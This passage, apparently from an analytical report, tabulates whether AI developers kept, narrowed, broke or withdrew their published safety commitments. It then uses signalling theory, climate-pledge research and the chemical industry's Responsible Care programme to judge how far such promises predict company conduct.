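|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
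| OpenAI | Assist a safer rival close to AGI | If-then | High | No | Yes | Cannot be checked |
| Google | Govern products by its AI Principles | Process | High | Only through leaks | Yes | Narrowed |
| Google | Double its ethics team | Resource | Medium | No | Yes | Cannot be checked |
| Microsoft | Review GPT-4 jointly with OpenAI before use | Process | Low | Only through leaks | No | Broken |
| Microsoft | Apply its Responsible AI Standard to Bing | Process | Medium | No | Yes | Cannot be checked |
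| OpenAI | Give 20% of secured compute to superalignment | Resource | High | Only through leaks | Yes | Narrowed |
| OpenAI | Test models before release | Process | Low | Partly | No | Kept |
| OpenAI | Allow more testing time, and let testers' doubts stop a launch | Process | Medium | No | Yes | Cannot be checked |
| Anthropic | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Process | Medium | Yes | Yes | Kept |
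| OpenAI | Match that access | Process | Medium | Yes | Yes | Narrowed |
| Google | Publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Disclosure | Low | Yes | No | Kept late |
| Several | Protect model weights, and most other White House promises | Mostly process | Medium | No | No | Cannot be checked |
| Several | Give British testers early access | Process | Low | No | No | Cannot be checked |
| Several | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Disclosure | Low | Yes | No | Kept by at least nine of sixteen |
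| Google, Anthropic | Hold back a model with intolerable risks (Seoul) | If-then | High | Partly | Thresholds only | Narrowed |
| OpenAI | Respect its 2023 limits on persuasion, self-copying and release | If-then | High | Partly | Yes | Openly withdrawn |
| OpenAI | Commission audits and test throughout training | Process | Medium | Partly | Yes | Narrowed |
| OpenAI | Test fine-tuned copies under the 2023 rules | Process | Medium | Partly | Yes | Broken, if press reports are right |
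| OpenAI | Test fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss | Process | Low | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| OpenAI | Apply the required safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra | If-then | Medium | No | Yes | Cannot be checked |
| OpenAI | Halt development at the Critical level | If-then | High | Partly | Yes | Narrowed |
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | If-then | High | Partly | Yes | Openly withdrawn |
| Anthropic | Apply ASL-3 protections against misuse | If-then | Medium | Partly | Yes | Kept |
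| Anthropic | Meet the original ASL-3 security standard | If-then | High | No | Yes | Narrowed |
| Anthropic | Define each level's tests in advance | Process | Low | Yes | Yes | Openly withdrawn |
| Anthropic | Run full tests every three months | Process | Low | No | Yes | Kept late |
| Anthropic | Design tests with a sixfold buffer | Process | Medium | No | Yes | Broken |
| Anthropic | Make a written case on AI research risks | If-then | Medium | Yes | Yes | Openly withdrawn |
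| Anthropic | Improve internal searches for jailbreaks | Process | Medium | No | Yes | Kept |
| Anthropic | Hold back the first Claude, 2022 | None | High | – | – | No promise |
| Anthropic | Withhold Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | None | High | – | – | No promise |
| Anthropic | Delay training by six weeks, 2026 | None | Medium | – | – | No promise |

### Patterns and exceptions

Of the eight high-cost promises, companies narrowed five and openly withdrew two. Outsiders cannot check whether the eighth, the Charter clause, has been kept. Of the eight low-cost promises, companies kept three (counting the Seoul deadline, which most signatories met) and kept two late. Hindsight may exaggerate this contrast, because a promise looks harder to keep once a company has abandoned it. One of the classifications is also debatable, since OpenAI could argue that it did halt work on its Critical model as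 promised.

Half of the demanding promises were never visibly triggered. Nobody has shown that a rival met the Charter's condition, or that any model required Anthropic to pause, exceeded OpenAI's 2023 limits or posed a risk that was intolerable under the Seoul text. The companies mostly changed such rules before they applied, so there are few cases in which a company faced a demanding rule that was still in force.

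When outsiders could fully check a promise, companies tended to keep it or openly withdraw it. They did so, sometimes late, in six of seven cases, the exception being OpenAI's pledge on access for evaluators. Some Seoul signatories also publicly missed their deadline. The three broken promises were all hard to see from outside, and the public learned of them through leaks, a newspaper investigation and Anthropic's own admission. The White House audit by Wang and colleagues fits this pattern, although its low scores for protecting model weights partly reflect companies' secrecy.

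Companies narrowed or withdrew ten of the 22 promises that they could rewrite alone, but only one of the seven that involved another party. That one was the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models, for which each company set its own thresholds. This seems to favor making promises to another party, although five of the seven were also easy to keep. In its India test, Microsoft also broke a rule it shared with OpenAI, even though keeping it would only have delayed the trial.

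Companies tended not to keep commitments that require a lot of work, and Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against misuse are the best counterexample. They required sustained work across the company, and Anthropic had them in place on time. Of the nine if-then promises, the promise to put these protections in place is the only one that a company clearly kept.

### When a promise is predictive

A promise is predictive if outsiders who learn of it should change their estimate of what the company will do. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

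If 30 out of 100 companies would pause in a dangerous situation, an outsider who knows nothing else should give each company a 30% chance of pausing. If all 30 pledge to pause, and 80% of the other 70 make the same pledge, then 30 of the 86 companies that pledged (30 + 56) would pause. A pledge therefore raises the estimate by only five points, to 35%. If only 20% of the others pledge, 30 of the 44 companies that pledged (30 + 14) would pause, and the estimate rises to 68%.

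In general, the new estimate is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), where *p* is the initial chance, *a* is the share of pausing companies that pledge, and *b* is the share of other companies that pledge. A pledge is informative only if *a* is much larger than *b*. If every company pledges, *a* equals *b* and the estimate stays at 30%.

Climate pledges have moved in that direction. In a sample of 1,974 large companies, the number with net-zero or similar commitments rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 (65%) in 2024, according to *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (2026). A pledge therefore set a company apart much less in 2024 than in 2019. Similarly, one AI developer had a safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and twelve had one by late 2025.

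The example assumes that every company that would pause says so beforehand. Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022 is evidence against this, since the company made no public promise. If careful companies avoid promises they might regret, and only 15 of the 30 that would pause make the pledge, along with 56 that would not, then a pledge lowers the estimated chance that a company would pause to 21%.

A pledge can also change conduct. If fear of embarrassment led eight of the 56 insincere companies to pause, 38 of the 86 companies would pause, or 44%. Whether companies keep a promise is a separate question from whether the promise helps predict what they will do. For example, the Seoul deadline revealed little about the three companies that had already published a framework.

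### What makes a pledge costly enough to inform

In signalling theory, a promise separates sincere companies from insincere ones if it is a greater burden on the insincere ones. If the burden is the same for every company, it merely discourages promises. CSET gives AI examples for several kinds of cost, including investment in testing facilities, which is an upfront expense, and accounting for the use of chips in data centres, which is an expense that lasts as long as the commitment. A testing facility is a weaker signal than its price suggests, because a company that would never delay a launch can still use one to improve its products. Continuing inspection is more informative, since it is mainly a burden to a company with something to hide.

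Most promises in the table had the opposite structure. The company benefited as soon as it announced the promise and would have to give something up only later, if at all, which makes such promises attractive to companies that do not intend to keep them. OpenAI's compute pledge helped it keep researchers, as Leike said. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, found the same structure in climate policy. Announcing a target improved a company's environmental ratings and the tone of its press coverage, but missing the target had no significant effect on either, or on the share price.

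There is some evidence that promises are more informative when they cost more. A second study, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), examined 2,417 announcements. On average, the company's shares lost 0.235% relative to expectations in the days around the announcement. The loss was larger for companies with a long record of reporting emissions or with outside assurance of their figures, presumably because investors believed these companies would spend the money needed to meet their targets. Companies whose shares fell more later cut their emissions intensity more. Among companies with a negative market reaction, only those that linked executives' pay to environmental and social goals made significant cuts.

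The average loss is small, and the study's results do not prove that the cost of announcing caused the later cuts. Still, they suggest checking whether investors expect an AI company's promise to hurt the company, whether outsiders verify it, and whether named managers face consequences. Anthropic's managers may face some. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of the company's policy, expects a missed safety goal to embarrass the company and count in performance reviews. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could go further by committing to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. Anthropic would have to pay for that commitment from the start, whatever its models turned out to be capable of.

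### Three explanations of revised promises

A company may revise a promise because it is yielding to competition, because it has learned that the promise was badly designed, or because the people who wanted it lost an argument inside the company.

Companies loosened rules shortly before the rules became burdensome, referred to their rivals, and moved in the same direction as one another, as we would expect if competition were the cause. OpenAI published its looser framework a day before releasing o3, and Anthropic reduced the range of insiders its security standard had to protect against eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicate in their frameworks that they consider a model's risk relative to competitors' models. By July 2026, the first four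 had weakened or voided pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

If a company changed a rule because of what it learned rather than because of competition, it should be able to describe a fault that appeared before the rule became burdensome, and the new rule should still serve the old purpose. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before Anthropic adopted it and three months before the company first applied ASL-3 safeguards. He described a fault unrelated to rivals. The security standard had directed effort toward protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the company, and he worried that this had displaced many small improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

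Karnofsky's other main complaint, that the threat of a pause distorted risk assessment, is harder to separate from competition. Distorting risk assessment is a real defect in a rule, but the distortion came from the harm a pause would do to the company, and much of that harm came from having rivals. Karnofsky put design flaws first among his reasons, but he also gave the competitive explanation when he wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity.

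Internal politics should matter most when a company's conduct changes with the people in charge, even if its written commitment stays the same. OpenAI's compute pledge is the clearest case, because the Superalignment team's compute shortage worsened after Sutskever lost his influence. At Anthropic, staff disagreed about what the rules meant. Karnofsky recalled that some believed the ASL-3 standard should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, while others thought it required less. He thought the stricter goal was unrealistic in the time available, and the lower one was probably achievable even without the limits on data.

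On this account, Anthropic's change to the footnote before launching Claude Opus 4 looks more like a late decision between two readings than a sudden retreat. But Anthropic chose the reading that was easier to meet when the harder one might have delayed a product.

Personnel at one company cannot explain why four companies with different leaders loosened the same kind of promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made its original promises. A newcomer may find it easier to give up a rule that others had defended in public, but Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023.

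Dated drafts and minutes would be the best evidence for deciding between the explanations, because they would show whether anyone objected to a rule before it threatened a launch. It would also be informative if a company restored a strict rule once it had a comfortable lead. For now, outsiders depend on published revision histories. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* concluded that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, observers cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

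Anthropic does publish a log of changes to its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the ninth version in less than three years and the fifth in 2026. Karnofsky objected to the charge that the company could revise its policy at any time, on the grounds that version 3.0 had taken a year of effort. Four more versions followed within five months, so only large changes seem to be difficult.

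Competition best explains which promises companies revised and when. Learning explains some of what replaced the old rules, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports. Politics explains the most in cases where a company left its promise in place but did not provide what it required.

### How far to trust the record

OpenAI and Anthropic made 20 of the 29 promises, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and all of the American companies faced the same change in federal policy after 2024. The 29 outcomes may therefore provide little more information than a handful of independent cases would.

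A company with more detailed rules has more ways to break them. Anthropic's late tests and missing buffer appear in the table because Anthropic admitted to them, and a more secretive company might have the same lapses but a cleaner record. Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect among companies that missed their emissions targets. The media covered only three of 88 failures, and all three companies had acknowledged them. Leaks add a different bias, because people are more likely to risk their jobs to report that a review went badly than that it went well.

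Those assessing the companies also have interests of their own. Critics of the industry compiled some of the evidence, and the companies assessed themselves in much of the rest. The Future of Life Institute, whose seven reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its own framework's wording "ambiguous". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* noted that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

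### Promises in other industries

Climate targets offer a much larger sample. Jiang and colleagues followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (9%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without ever disclosing the results. Google's plan to double its ethics team would belong in this last group.

Some of the companies that went silent had replaced their target with a more ambitious one. The researchers could calculate results for the silent companies with an absolute target, and 63% of those would have missed it. If that share held for all 320 silent companies, about 202 more companies missed their targets, and the true success rate was about 72%. AI developers kept eight of the 22 promises with a known outcome, or 36%, counting those kept late. The gap is weak evidence about relative honesty, because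 the AI cases include only promises that had come under pressure.

Companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met fewer targets, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggested that dropping a target may be less damaging than missing it under scrutiny, though companies elsewhere may also have overstated their success. California's SB 53 could have a similar effect because it penalises developers for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

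The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer match in one respect, because its members were trying to reassure a public that feared their products. The American trade association began it in 1989, five years after the pesticide plant disaster in Bhopal, India. Nash observed that trade associations adopt environmental codes in industries that people consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

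King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether such a programme could work without penalties. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even a powerful association's influence on its members and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Lenox told Duke's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that joining cost little and nobody enforced the rules (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). His study covered 1,500 chemical companies and accounted for differences in plant size and products. Georgia-Pacific, a member, still considered the programme effective.

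*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems that arise when one company's failure harms a whole industry. Careless companies may join a self-regulation program to benefit from the other members' reputation (adverse selection), members may become less careful once they have joined (moral hazard), and companies that stay out may benefit without contributing (free riding). AI developers that sign a joint statement and then publish a vague framework invite suspicion of adverse selection and moral hazard.

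King was more hopeful later, arguing in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes have a credible outside threat, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. He wrote that his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. Outside evaluators began working inside AI companies only in late 2026, so nearly all the promises in the table date from a period without regular impartial checks.

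The comparison fails where speed matters. A manufacturer that cuts its emissions can keep selling its products, whereas a developer that pauses may lose customers within weeks. Companies can also measure emissions in tonnes against a target for a fixed year, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. An average over a thousand companies is also a poor guide to a single chief executive's decision. A success rate of 60% to 70% is a reasonable starting estimate for promises by AI developers that are easy to keep, dated and measurable, but it is far too high for a promise to pause.

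### Would the same pattern hold in a crisis?

The past record might underestimate how cautious a developer would be if it found strong signs that its newest model could cause a catastrophe while a rival was a few weeks behind. In most of the earlier episodes, the likely harm was embarrassment, bias or a badly informed public, and leaders may behave differently when many lives are at stake. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted access to its best model after finding that it had unusually dangerous hacking abilities. Developers have to recognize a danger before they can show this kind of restraint, and a crisis might make the danger easier to recognize.

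Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke important promises, and he sees more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later. He cited Anthropic's refusal of the US government's military demands. Karnofsky also believes a company could be right to pause alone in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. He will not turn them into a commitment because they depend on the political situation and on what evidence would persuade other people.

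The main weakness in the hopeful argument is that the danger may be clear enough to worry the developer but still too uncertain to convince anyone else. Anthropic was in this position with its biology tests, and Karnofsky expects such periods to last a long time. He argued that a company that paused during one would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

The prize would also be larger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fierce competition may distort how developers weigh the costs and benefits of safety. Some people who care about safety now favour racing on principle. Mowshowitz quotes one, who writes as davidad, saying that racing is the right move in 2026 "not just for profit" but for most people's prospects. If the staff who used to argue for delay adopt this view, a company could lose its internal opposition to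 racing when it most needs it.

Forecasts made inside the industry have already proved too optimistic. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once thought there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Oliver Habryka, a critic, opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market's probability had fallen to about 0%. Hubinger has since said that people should put less weight on the theory behind such policies, because it depended on governments turning them into regulation (the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong). Karnofsky does not expect any frontier developer to slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's partial halt in August 2026 is some evidence against his view, but it lasted only weeks.

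The companies' decision-making arrangements are another reason to expect continuity. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for actions as serious as a pause. It is often unclear who makes the final decision, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Unless the companies change these arrangements, the people who rewrote the earlier rules, or successors with the same powers, would also decide what to do in a crisis.

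The strongest reason to doubt any forecast is that the best-known safety delays since ChatGPT's release have lasted only between ten days and nine weeks. No developer, whether or not it had promised to pause, has yet attempted anything close to the years-long pause that Karnofsky thought the strictest safeguards might require.
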